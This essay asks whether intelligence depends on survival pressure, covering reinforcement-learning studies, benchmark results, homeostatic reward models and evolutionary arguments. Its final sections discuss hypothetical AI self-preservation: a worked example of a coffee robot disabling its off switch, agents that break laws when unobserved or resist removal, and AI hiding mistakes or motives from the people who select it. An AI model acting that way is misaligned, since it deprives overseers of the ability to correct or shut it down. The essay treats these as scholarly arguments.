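R1-Zero was awkward to use. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, with example conversations, further training on checkable answers and, at the end, preference rewards. The scores below are percentages:

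| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before its last stage | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 mathematics | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Following precise instructions | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Answers that a judge prefers to a rival's | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

In the last stage, the model's answers became much more appealing to the judge, another language model, while its maths and science scores hardly changed. That stage also rewarded correct answers, so the table does not fully isolate the effect of the preference rewards. But R1-Zero had already reached nearly the same maths score without preference training. Preference training, the objective closest to a service goal, apparently made the model's ability easier to use but added little to it.

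### How far the ability reaches

Language models improved greatly between R1 and late 2026. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, reports a score of 97.6 percent on the corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5 Pro solved 13 percent of the original version's problems in a single run.

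The figure comes from a table published by OpenAI, which also funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems with their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. This access probably does not explain most of the improvement. Five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved at least once were among the 20 that Epoch had withheld. In OpenAI's table, Claude Fable 5.1, from its rival Anthropic, also scored 87.8 percent on the corrected set.

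ARC-AGI-3 is less like schoolwork. It consists of simple-looking games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a second harness, which also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations.

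The lower score is the fairer comparison with other companies' models, because all the models use the same software. The higher score shows what Astra can do with a better memory. In that setup, at its highest effort setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 percent of levels. The players were members of the public who had not been selected for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life.

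By November, Astra was no longer the leading model. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its combined index of tests and GPT-6.2 Astra second, five points above GPT-6 Astra.

The same models can be surprisingly bad at housework. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports a test in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 71 points out of 100. It could play a toy piano and move round a warehouse, but no model put any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed a total of five dishes in the rack. They had persistent trouble grasping objects.

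Moravec noted a similar contrast between computers that played excellent chess and robots that struggled to pick up the pieces. The gap may now be closing. On another test, with a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra 29.8 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Despite this weakness, a system that can do research-level mathematics, write software and learn unfamiliar games reaches goals in many environments, so it is intelligent under Legg and Hutter's definition.

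### What does reinforcement learning add?

R1-Zero's results make it tempting to give reinforcement learning most of the credit for reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that it mostly brings out what the base model could already do. They gave base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model has a 2 percent chance of success on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

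1 − 0.98^k

That is 2 percent for one attempt and about 92 percent for 128.

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. During another training run, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Chae and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern after self-play.

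A base model might have guessed some correct answers, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its rare successes. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to five of the six hard AIME problems where they could judge the reasoning clearly. The pattern was the same in programming, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because a solution has to pass every test.

They also checked whether the trained models' solutions were unlikely under the base model. They measured this with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and is low when a model predicts a text well. These solutions had low perplexity under the base model, so it could plausibly have written them. But this part of the study used only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

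Guo and colleagues partly agree. They write that base models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that the key to unlocking it is hard questions and a reliable way to check answers. The disagreement is mainly about whether reinforcement learning can do more than unlock that potential.

One reply is that a model can hardly do a task if it succeeds only once in 50 attempts. Someone who gives 50 answers and cannot tell which one is right does not know the answer. If intelligence means reaching goals, then succeeding more reliably makes a model more intelligent. Reliability is still a problem for the newest models. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis correctly on all five attempts.

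Small improvements can also combine into something the base model would almost never produce, much as natural selection builds complicated organs. If a problem takes four steps and the base model gets each step right 10 percent of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts. It has only about a 2.5 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training on easier problems raises its success rate at each step to 80 percent, it will solve the whole problem in about 41 percent of its attempts.

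*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that training a model on problems in a suitable order can take it beyond its base model. Yue and colleagues' trained models lost variety as they improved, which could prevent this. A process that discards unusual solutions early may have nothing left to build on later. Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulated populations had the same problem when only the most knowledgeable individuals had offspring.

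Yue and colleagues do not claim that the limit is permanent. Their mathematics models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters and answered each question in a single response, without tools or an environment to explore. They leave open whether a model trained for much longer could outperform the base model, and they suggest that repeated interaction with an environment might help. OpenAI says Astra resulted from advances in both pre-training and reinforcement learning but does not measure their separate contributions, so Astra's scores can't settle the dispute.

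In the models that researchers have studied openly, most of the ability came from training to predict text, and reinforcement learning made that ability far more dependable. People outside the companies that built the newest models don't know whether reinforcement learning contributed a larger share of the ability in those models.

### Did the models inherit their intelligence?

If prediction supplied most of the ability, it matters that people wrote nearly all of the text and that survival pressure shaped their brains. Human writing includes proofs, plans, arguments, and corrected mistakes as well as facts, so a network that predicts it well must reproduce some of the thinking behind it. A sceptic can therefore say that language models show only that intelligence can be copied. On this account, survival pressure produced intelligence over hundreds of millions of years, and engineers found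 an easy way to transfer it.

Yue and colleagues' own experiments lend this some support. They compared reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. After distillation, the smaller model solved problems that its base version could not solve even with many attempts. If imitating a better reasoner's text can give a model new patterns of reasoning, then training on trillions of words written by people may do the same on a much larger scale.

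Guo and colleagues concede in an appendix that the text used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base included a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of reasoning. This allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. Only the last phase of R1-Zero's training used no human examples. Some of the web pages in the base model's training text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so part of what R1-Zero inherited from people came indirectly, through those models.

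The trouble with laundry also fits the sceptic's account. People rarely write down how to close their fingers around a plate, because they do it without thinking. Evolution built that skill into brains and bodies, and very little of it got into the text. The models are weakest at roughly the skills that text leaves out. However, software accounts for some of the weakness. In an experiment Laurente-Ticong describes, improved control software alone raised GPT-6 Astra's success at standing three bottles upright with robot arms from 5 attempts in 10 to all 10.

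This objection weakens the claim that a goal other than survival is sufficient for intelligence. Predicting text was sufficient when the text came from intelligent animals, but what the same objective would produce without them remains an open question. The objection does not show that intelligence requires survival pressure on the system itself, because language models had none and are intelligent by the working definition.

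The objection also attributes too much to survival pressure. González-Forero's model of foraging could account for the weight of the human brain but not for algebra. People developed algebra over centuries by teaching one another and writing things down, and no child invents it alone. Human mathematicians, like language models, borrow nearly all their methods. Both learn from material that evolved minds produced, but a child learns with an evolved brain, while a language model learns with a network and a training procedure that engineers designed.

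### Results that were not in the text

Several recent results suggest that language models can solve problems that nobody had solved, which they would fail to do if they only repeated what people had written. AI Paper Delta's *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem* reports that an OpenAI model solved an open problem about hypergraphs, and that Will Brian, the mathematician who contributed the problem, confirmed the solution. Models from Anthropic and Google later solved it too.

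A result on prime numbers shows more clearly what was new. For more than a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240. According to OpenAI, Astra helped to reduce it to 186. The company has published the proof, so other mathematicians can check it, but it is unclear how much of the work Astra did. A proof of the new bound could not have been in Astra's training text, because nobody had found one yet.

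These results rule out copied answers but not borrowed methods, because a model can combine known techniques in a way that nobody had tried. Similarly, ARC Prize found that Astra, when playing ARC-AGI-3, invented a compact notation for each unfamiliar game to record where objects were and which moves to make in what order. Each notation was new but resembled the algebra and computer code that people write.

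Familiar material also seems to help a good deal. OpenAI tested whether Astra could turn known software flaws into working attacks, and it succeeded every time on the standard set. Because the model might have seen these flaws in training, OpenAI built another set from flaws that came to light between June and August 2026, and Astra succeeded on 39 percent of those. The newer flaws may have been harder to exploit, but the drop is large enough to suggest that some of the perfect score came from familiarity. During the same test, however, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

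Uneven performance can also make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it credits with proving a long-standing conjecture in graph theory, did badly at simple puzzle games. The model's score tripled when the software preserved its earlier reasoning, so much of its apparent weakness came from forgetting rather than from a lack of human writing about such tasks.

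### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could start by removing every passage about one subject, such as probability, from the training text. They would train a model on the rest, reward it for correct answers to probability problems, and compare it with an identical model trained on the full text. If the first model worked out the missing methods for itself, reinforcement learning would have added something that the text did not supply. If it stayed far behind the second after long training, the case that models inherit such abilities from text would be stronger. The filtering would be difficult because ideas about chance also turn up in writing about card games, insurance and the weather.

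Even if the experiment succeeded, a sceptic could reply that the model had learned how to reason from the remaining text. A stricter experiment would compare a network trained on human text with two networks trained without any human writing. The first of these two, built identically to the text-trained network, would learn to predict other orderly material, such as the output of randomly generated programs or recordings of the natural world. The second would act in a large simulated world and earn rewards for reaching goals that people had set. All three networks would get the same amount of computation, and the researchers would then test them on unfamiliar games that require no language.

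If the networks without human text performed nearly as well as the first one, inheritance would not be necessary for broad ability. Poor performance would be harder to interpret, because the simulated world might have been too simple or the training too short. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment at several sizes to see whether the gap narrowed. So far, the million-parameter network that learned from generated programs is only a first step toward such an experiment.

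If the simulated world also included networks that competed only to reproduce, the experiment would provide the comparison missing from the work on digital organisms.

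## The argument that intelligence requires a self to maintain

Some sceptics accept that language models have some intelligence but say they inherited it from people. Other critics think a system that works only on goals people have given it can imitate intelligence but never have it, however well it performs.

Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. A living thing has to keep itself going. If it stops taking in food and repairing itself, it falls apart.
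2. Some events are therefore good or bad for it. Finding sugar is good for a bacterium, whatever anyone else wants.
3. Understanding depends on events mattering in this way, and so does agency, the capacity to act on one's own behalf.
4. Nothing is good or bad for a machine that serves other people's goals, so it neither understands nor acts.

Few people would dispute that food is good for a bacterium. It is harder to show how needing things to survive leads to understanding, and the critics disagree about exactly what a machine would need in order to understand.

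### What the machine is supposed to lack

Daeyeol Lee, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, defines intelligence as life's ability to solve complex problems in varied environments in order to replicate itself, according to The Next Web's *AI must have its own goals to be truly intelligent* (2021), a review of his book *Birth of Intelligence*. By this definition, bacteria and trees have some intelligence, while AI systems are only "surrogates of human intelligence", because people choose the problems that AI systems solve. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Q&A* (2020) quotes him as saying that people will have created true artificial intelligence only when they create artificial life that can physically replicate.

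*Defining intelligence a talk with Daeyeol Lee* (The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, 2023) describes Lee's example of a parasitic worm that can reproduce only inside a bird and makes infected snails sit in bright sunlight, where birds eat them. Lee attributes the snail's behaviour to the worm's intelligence and, likewise, an AI system's behaviour to its designers' intelligence. But AlphaZero's designers could not have found its best moves. Lee also describes the brain as an agent of the genes, and by the same reasoning the intelligence behind a mathematician's proofs would belong to her genes.

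Ezequiel Di Paolo, and later Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke, made self-maintenance, rather than reproduction, the requirement. On their view, a system has a perspective of its own only if it continually produces and sustains itself, and can adjust before it breaks down. A body with sensors isn't enough, because an ordinary robot's body stays intact whether or not the robot does anything useful. *The Problem of Meaning* makes the related argument that the information computers process means something only to their users.

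Self-maintenance and reproduction are separate requirements, and an organism can do very badly at the first while doing well at the second. The males of some marsupial species, for example, reproduce successfully but die after a single mating season.

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, object to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, because such definitions don't specify whose goals they are. They think an intelligent agent should put self-preservation above its other goals. Animals sense how well their bodies are doing through feelings, which Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes as signals that something needs repair. Man and Damasio want engineers to build robots from soft materials, with bodies the robots have to look after. Unlike Lee, they make a testable prediction, that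 such robots would work better across a range of environments.

*Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, 2024) argues that the order of learning matters. An animal first learns to predict what its own actions will do to its body and surroundings, because its life depends on this, and its later knowledge builds on that foundation. According to the article's highlights, reprinted in MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future direction* (2024), this gives living things "a core understanding and a sense of mattering". A language model, by contrast, starts with text. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) extends the argument to robots, holding that reasoning, planning and communication grow out of early mechanisms for prediction and control, and that current robots largely lack these mechanisms.

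Jaeger (2023) makes the strictest version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, a response to the first widely used language models. He borrows a list of seven components of general intelligence from Roitblat, the critic of *Reward is enough*. Computers can handle reasoning, problem solving and some learning, but Jaeger thinks they cannot handle the other four: common sense, setting one's own goals, coping with ambiguity and creating new ways to represent knowledge.

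Jaeger traces the problem with goals to how organisms are organised. A cell makes its own proteins, but they fold correctly only in the right chemical conditions. A membrane maintains those conditions by controlling what enters and leaves, and the cell's metabolism produces the membrane. These parts depend on one another and together keep the cell in existence. Biologists call this self-manufacture autopoiesis. Jaeger argues that it gives even a bacterium its own goal of staying alive, whereas a program gets its instructions, data and objective from outside.

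### Hunger as a reward

Some engineers and neuroscientists have tried to give artificial agents needs. They start from homeostasis, the process that keeps internal conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within the limits an organism needs to survive. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the choice of reward in ordinary reinforcement learning is largely arbitrary. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the reward comes from changes in the agent's internal state.

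The standard version is by Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They call the distance between an animal's internal state and its healthy state the drive:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of one variable, such as blood sugar, and h₁* is its healthy level. The numbers n and m control how quickly the drive grows as the animal's condition gets worse. The reward for an action is the resulting fall in drive:

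r = D before − D after

Suppose n is 4, m is 2 and the agent has only its energy level to regulate. The drive is then the square of the energy deficit. A meal that supplies 2 units of energy has these effects:

| Energy deficit before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same meal gives the hungrier agent more than four times as much reward, and an agent with no deficit would do better not to eat it. The difference between the two hungry agents depends on the shape of the curve. If n and m were equal, the drive would be the size of the deficit, and both hungry agents would get a reward of 2.

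Other needs also affect the value of the meal. If the agent with an energy deficit of 3 also has a water deficit of 4, the meal reduces its drive only from √(81 + 256) to √(1 + 256), about 18.4 to 16.0. The meal is then worth about 2.3 instead of 8. Keramati and Gutkin cite similar effects in animals, such as hunger reducing interest in sex.

They also prove that an agent that maximises these rewards keeps itself as close to its healthy state as it can, provided it values later rewards less than earlier ones. The reason is easiest to see in separate time steps. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on. The first reward is D₀ − D₁, the second is D₁ − D₂, and the discounted total comes to

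G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change its starting drive, D₀, so it can increase the total reward only by keeping its later drives low. If γ were 1, the rewards over any period would add up to the starting drive minus the final one. An agent could then nearly starve halfway through without losing any reward, as long as it recovered by the end.

Keramati and Gutkin compared their model with simpler ones by trying to reproduce an experiment on thirsty animals. The animals had learned to press a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water to the mouths of one group and through a tube into the stomachs of the other. Animals that could taste the water pressed the yellow key more and more, then gradually stopped as their thirst went away. The animals with tubes never learned to press it. The homeostatic agents behaved in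 the same way because they used a drink's taste to estimate how much it would help. According to Keramati and Gutkin, ordinary reinforcement learning explains only the rise in pressing, and older models of bodily regulation explain only the fall.

The test measured how closely the model matched an animal, so the result is good evidence about thirst but does not bear on whether agents with needs become more intelligent than agents rewarded for something else.

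### A network that feeds on digits

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, did compare performance. They trained small neural networks to recognise handwritten digits and let the digits affect the networks' learning rate, which controls how much each example changes a network's parameters. Digits 5 to 9 raised the rate and 0 to 4 lowered it. After every 100 images, the network could "ingest" the current digit or reject it. To decide, it tested how accurately a copy of itself would classify recent images at the new rate and at the old one, and chose the better option.

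The researchers made the task harder by swapping labels, so that every picture of a 0 might now count as a 9. They compared the needy network with one that had a constant learning rate and one whose learning rate changed at random. Without swaps, the constant-rate network was the most accurate, and the needy one did slightly worse. When the labels changed about every 100 images, the constant-rate network fell almost to the level of guessing, while the needy one kept improving.

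Man and colleagues attribute the network's success to its vulnerability, since a network that misreads a digit may damage its own ability to learn. But any sensible way of adjusting its learning rate benefits a network in a changing world. The researchers did not compare their network with one that used Adam, a standard method that adapts the size of each parameter's changes, or with one that ran the same test on itself and could pick the better rate. Their published pseudocode also changes the rate according to the digit the network predicts. If the experiments worked that way, a network that mistook a 9 for a 0 was not exposed to the effect of a 9, so it was hardly vulnerable.

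A better test would use two identical robots with the same training time in the same house. One would have to manage its own battery and wear, while people would maintain the other and reward it only for useful work. If the first robot coped much better with unfamiliar rooms and jobs, the result would support Man and Damasio's prediction.

### Ability, meaning or consciousness?

If the argument is about what machines can do, language models are strong evidence against it, because they prove new theorems and learn unfamiliar games without having bodies to maintain. Jaeger accepted that algorithms would beat people at particular tasks, but he denied that they could create new ways to represent what they know. Yet GPT-6 Astra invented a notation for each game in ARC-AGI-3.

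Jaeger could reply that these games belong to what he calls a small world, where every problem has a precise definition. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and misleading and it is often unclear what the problem is. A family home is closer to a large world, so the models' trouble with laundry and dishwashers fits his view, but a lack of practice at grasping things would explain it just as well. If a robot with no stake in its own survival ran an unfamiliar household for months and dealt with problems nobody had pointed out, that would count heavily against the claim about ability.

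Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, are more cautious about current models. They accept that with large and varied enough data, agency "may be unnecessary", and that for many practical purposes it may not matter how a robot acquired its skills. They still expect a system that learns only from human data to reach a limit, because it can't experiment. Animals choose what to look at, act, and find out what happens, which helps them tell causes from coincidences.

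The case for experimenting is strong, but it doesn't depend on having a life to preserve. AlphaZero learned from the results of its own moves, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from its own attempts at maths problems. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston's own example is a digital sports coach that learns through its actions which advice improves athletes' performance. Nothing in the example requires the coach to keep itself alive.

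The argument is more convincing as a claim about meaning than as a claim about intelligence. When a model finds a tumour in a scan, the tumour matters to the patient and probably not to the model, but the diagnosis may still have taken intelligence. Lee can deny this only because his definition of intelligence requires the problem to be the system's own. No observation could refute a definition, but we can ask whether it is useful. His counts a tree as intelligent but not a machine that proves theorems, which is far from what most people mean by the word.

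In the Science News interview *‘Feeling & Knowing’ explores the origin and evolution of consciousness*, Damasio also said that robots would need some vulnerability to be conscious, and that a computer able to sense deviations from a healthy state would be on the way to having feelings. He may be right, but there is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, so a robot's behavior would not settle the question, even if it exactly matched a vulnerable animal's.

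Agency and intelligence may also be separable. Like Jaeger, Ali Hossaini of King's College London contrasts organisms that maintain themselves with machines that have assigned goals, but he points out that bacteria, slime moulds and insects had robust agency long before cognition evolved. He therefore worries about digital systems that acquire this kind of agency without being especially intelligent. If bacteria can have agency with so little intelligence, the claim that intelligence requires agency needs a separate argument, and the four steps don't include one.

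### Is a programmed need a real one?

Adding a survival reward, as homeostatic reinforcement learning does, does not clearly answer critics who say intelligence needs a drive to survive. The designer chooses that reward, so survival becomes another designed goal, like clean kitchens or round pebbles, and it is hard to see why this one should turn imitation into understanding. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), which favours rewards of this kind, acknowledges that designers must first define the machine's internal environment.

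The defenders reply that a programmed need is not a real one. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent began 30 units from its healthy state and never moved more than 40 units from it in a million trials. Going further would only have brought a larger penalty, even though the agent's behavior looks like that of an animal avoiding danger. Man and colleagues make this criticism of earlier "homeostatic" machines, whose designers programmed them to keep some arbitrary number within a range.

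Proponents of this argument instead want vulnerability, which *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) defines as a loop in which an agent's condition affects its ability to maintain that condition. A pebble collector that has a bad day gets a low score but starts the next day with all its skills, whereas a hungry animal grows weak, which makes food harder to find. This loop gives the agent a reason to plan ahead, but a designer can program it too, for instance by slowing a robot's processor as its battery runs down.

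The objection also can't simply be that the need came from someone else. If a need has to originate with the creature that has it, hunger doesn't qualify, because no animal chose its own healthy temperature or blood sugar. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution set these values, along with n and m.

Jaeger answers that organisms make themselves. A robot stays intact when its battery runs flat, so its owner can recharge it a month later, but nobody can restart a starved animal, because the process that held its body together has stopped. He doesn't think simulating self-manufacture would help, because software runs in isolation from the physical details of its hardware, whereas a cell's genes contain the instructions for making the enzymes that read them. If anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, he expects it to come from a biological laboratory.

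Whether that matters depends on whether simulated intelligence is real intelligence. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, but a simulated calculator still adds. Being alive is probably more like the storm, so Jaeger has a good case that a simulated cell is not alive and has no needs. Finding a proof is more like adding, because a correct proof is correct whatever produced it. Jaeger would have to show that general intelligence is like the storm, and his case relies mainly on his starting assumption that intelligence includes setting one's own goals.

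Engineers may build machines with needs anyway, if only because a robot that notices damage early is cheaper to run. Man and colleagues ask "what could possibly go wrong?" with robots built for self-preservation, and propose giving them more feelings as a safeguard, so that they can understand the self-interest of others.

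## Whether AI built for service comes under survival pressure

Man and colleagues propose building self-preservation into robots, but most companies want AI systems that answer questions, write software or run errands. Survival could still come to matter in such systems in two ways. A system might work out that it has to keep running to do its job. Or competition among AI systems might leave more copies of the ones that protect themselves, even if nobody wanted that trait.

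A single AI system that plans ahead could end up stopping people from switching it off. Selection could produce the same behavior in systems that don't plan, but it requires many systems, inherited differences between them and enough generations. The two processes are easy to confuse because they can have the same result, but only selection is survival pressure in the strict sense.

### Keeping the coffee robot running

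In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AIs will have a strong drive to preserve themselves unless their makers explicitly design them otherwise, as *The Selfish Machine* reports. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes Stuart Russell's short version of the argument, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally that some instrumental goals help an agent achieve almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. These instrumental goals include staying in operation, gathering resources and preventing anyone from changing the final goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

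Suppose a robot has a 95 percent chance of delivering coffee if nobody switches it off, and a 10 percent chance of being switched off on the way. Its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent. If it disables the switch first, its chance rises to 95 percent. A robot whose only objective is to deliver coffee will therefore disable the switch, even though it has no fear of death. If its objective counts a delivery as 1 and subtracts 0.2 for tampering with the switch, tampering has an expected score of 0.75, compared with 0.855 for leaving the switch alone, so the robot does better to leave it alone.

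An instrumental reason to survive has limits that an animal's fear does not. A robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee has no reason to keep running once the coffee is on the table. It also has no reason to resist being shut down if a second robot is ready to deliver the coffee equally well, whereas a frightened animal stays afraid even if another animal could take its place.

In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler accepts the argument for systems that act on final goals, the condition Bostrom also set, but denies that every intelligent system acts on such goals. A language model can write a plan for fetching coffee, note that the robot must stay switched on, and do nothing further. Drexler adds that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all. Rewards during training adjust its parameters and don't accumulate into a stock it has to protect.

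For large projects, Drexler would divide the work so that no single system needs a lasting goal. Some models would propose plans and others would assess them. People would choose a plan, and separate systems would carry out limited tasks with limited authority and money. Knowledge could still accumulate without any particular copy of a system lasting, because many copies can share updates from their experience.

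Drexler is right that intelligence alone doesn't give a system a reason to survive, but his condition may not be hard to meet. If a company gives an agent money and tools and leaves it alone for a day to finish a project, the agent acts on a goal for long enough to disable its off switch. The agents that Silver and Sutton propose, which would work for months to improve a user's fitness or exam results, are more like the coffee robot than the model that only writes a plan. Drexler allows that some uses of AI might lead to self-preserving behaviour, so the disagreement is largely about how common those uses will be.

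The agent must also know that people can switch it off and that it could prevent them. Boudry and Friederich discuss this as "situational awareness", a system's knowledge of what it is, how people trained it and how it affects the world. AlphaZero lacks this knowledge, so it protects its king but not the computer it runs on. Boudry and Friederich report that many people expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with situational awareness, because such systems will be more powerful.

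### Competition between firms

The argument from selection is older than computers. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made the argument much more carefully in 2023.

Hendrycks applies Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI: there are many AI systems and they differ, some do better than others in a competitive economy, and later systems keep or copy features of the successful ones. If that is enough for natural selection, LeCun and Zador were wrong to say that AI is not subject to it.

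Hendrycks then asks which features would spread. A company that lets AI agents make decisions may act faster and more cheaply than a rival that waits for human approval, so competition pushes firms to hand over more decisions. An agent that is willing to break the law when it won't get caught has more options than one that always obeys it. An agent that people find hard to remove stays in use longer. Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, not that they have selfish feelings. He expects the process to be quick because software can go through many generations in the time it takes a child to grow up.

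Suppose 1 percent of the agents in use have such a trait, and each leaves 5 percent more copies per generation than an ordinary agent. After about 95 generations, half the agents will have it. That takes about eight years at one generation a month, or less than two at one a week. But if customers and developers notice and avoid the trait, so that these agents leave 5 percent fewer copies than ordinary ones, their share falls below one in 10,000 over the same 95 generations. Competition can spread the trait or remove it, depending on what the people who choose the agents reward.

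### Domesticated software

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but dog breeding meets them too, since the conditions apply whether or not a person does the selecting. Hendrycks's evidence that selection produces selfishness comes mainly from wild species, which people don't breed. People often kill dogs that attack humans, or at least prevent them from breeding, so a mild temper can increase a dog's fitness.

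To explain the difference, Boudry and Friederich use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats natural selection as a matter of degree. A process can be more Darwinian in one respect and less in another. Most computer viruses, for example, copy themselves but have no source of new variation, so they are a marginal case. Commercial AI differs from wild animals in several respects:

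| | Wild animals | Commercial AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of differences | Mostly small, undirected genetic changes | Often large changes that engineers design |
| Inheritance | Mainly from parents | From earlier versions and from rivals' ideas |
| What decides success | Conditions that nobody planned | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

They think the last row matters most. They define an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction, so house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI systems are still domesticated in this sense. People decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models.

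Boudry and Friederich point out that domesticated AI need not be safe. Domestication means that people control reproduction, but they may select for harmful traits. An army could select AI systems for killing efficiently, just as people have bred vicious fighting dogs.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition can make a dangerous technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades. They admit that AI will be harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and engineers don't understand much of what happens inside it. But they think neither problem makes selection blind, since breeders selected successfully for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

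The airline comparison works only if buyers can see the failures, because otherwise they can't punish the seller. Plane crashes are widely reported, but a company may never learn that its AI agent hid a mistake. Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that conceals its selfish motives from the people selecting it. They object that this threatens to make the argument circular, because the AI must already be selfish to have a reason to hide anything.

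The instrumental argument avoids this circularity. An agent with any goal that its developers would remove has a reason to hide that goal, even if the goal isn't selfish. Boudry and Friederich would reply, correctly, that this isn't natural selection unless selfishness builds up over generations, and they set instrumental convergence aside at the start. But working out whether AI built for service will protect itself requires considering instrumental reasoning and selection together, because instrumental reasoning could produce the first hidden motives and poor selection could then let them spread.

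### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry addressed the dispute in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, which correspond to domestication because people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, which correspond to going feral because systems succeed through whatever helps them spread in an open environment. They warn that ecosystems reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, as Tierra did with very simple programs.

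If simple programs can do this, the danger could arise before AI reaches human-level intelligence. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release about the article, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more intelligent than itself. It adds that AI systems share resources with people, so an efficient self-copying system would eventually divert resources that people need.

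Müller and colleagues think the comparison with livestock is falsely reassuring even in a breeder scenario. Farmers selected animals for traits that don't help them escape, such as the taste of their milk. Developers select AI systems for cognitive capacity, the advantage that lets people stay in control.

Their description of breeding leaves out that breeders can deliberately make an animal easier to control, as Belyaev did by selecting foxes only for tameness. AI developers do something similar when they retrain models that misbehave. Boudry cites the commentator Will Rinehart's observation that successive models have scored better on tests of alignment, meaning agreement with what people want from them. The important question is whether control improves as fast as capacity. Livestock breeding provides no evidence on this, because farmers never made cows much more intelligent.

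Boudry offers chess computers as a better comparison. Developers have selected them for ability for decades, and they now play far better than any human grandmaster but are no harder to control. In his view, a desire to survive or dominate has to come either from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

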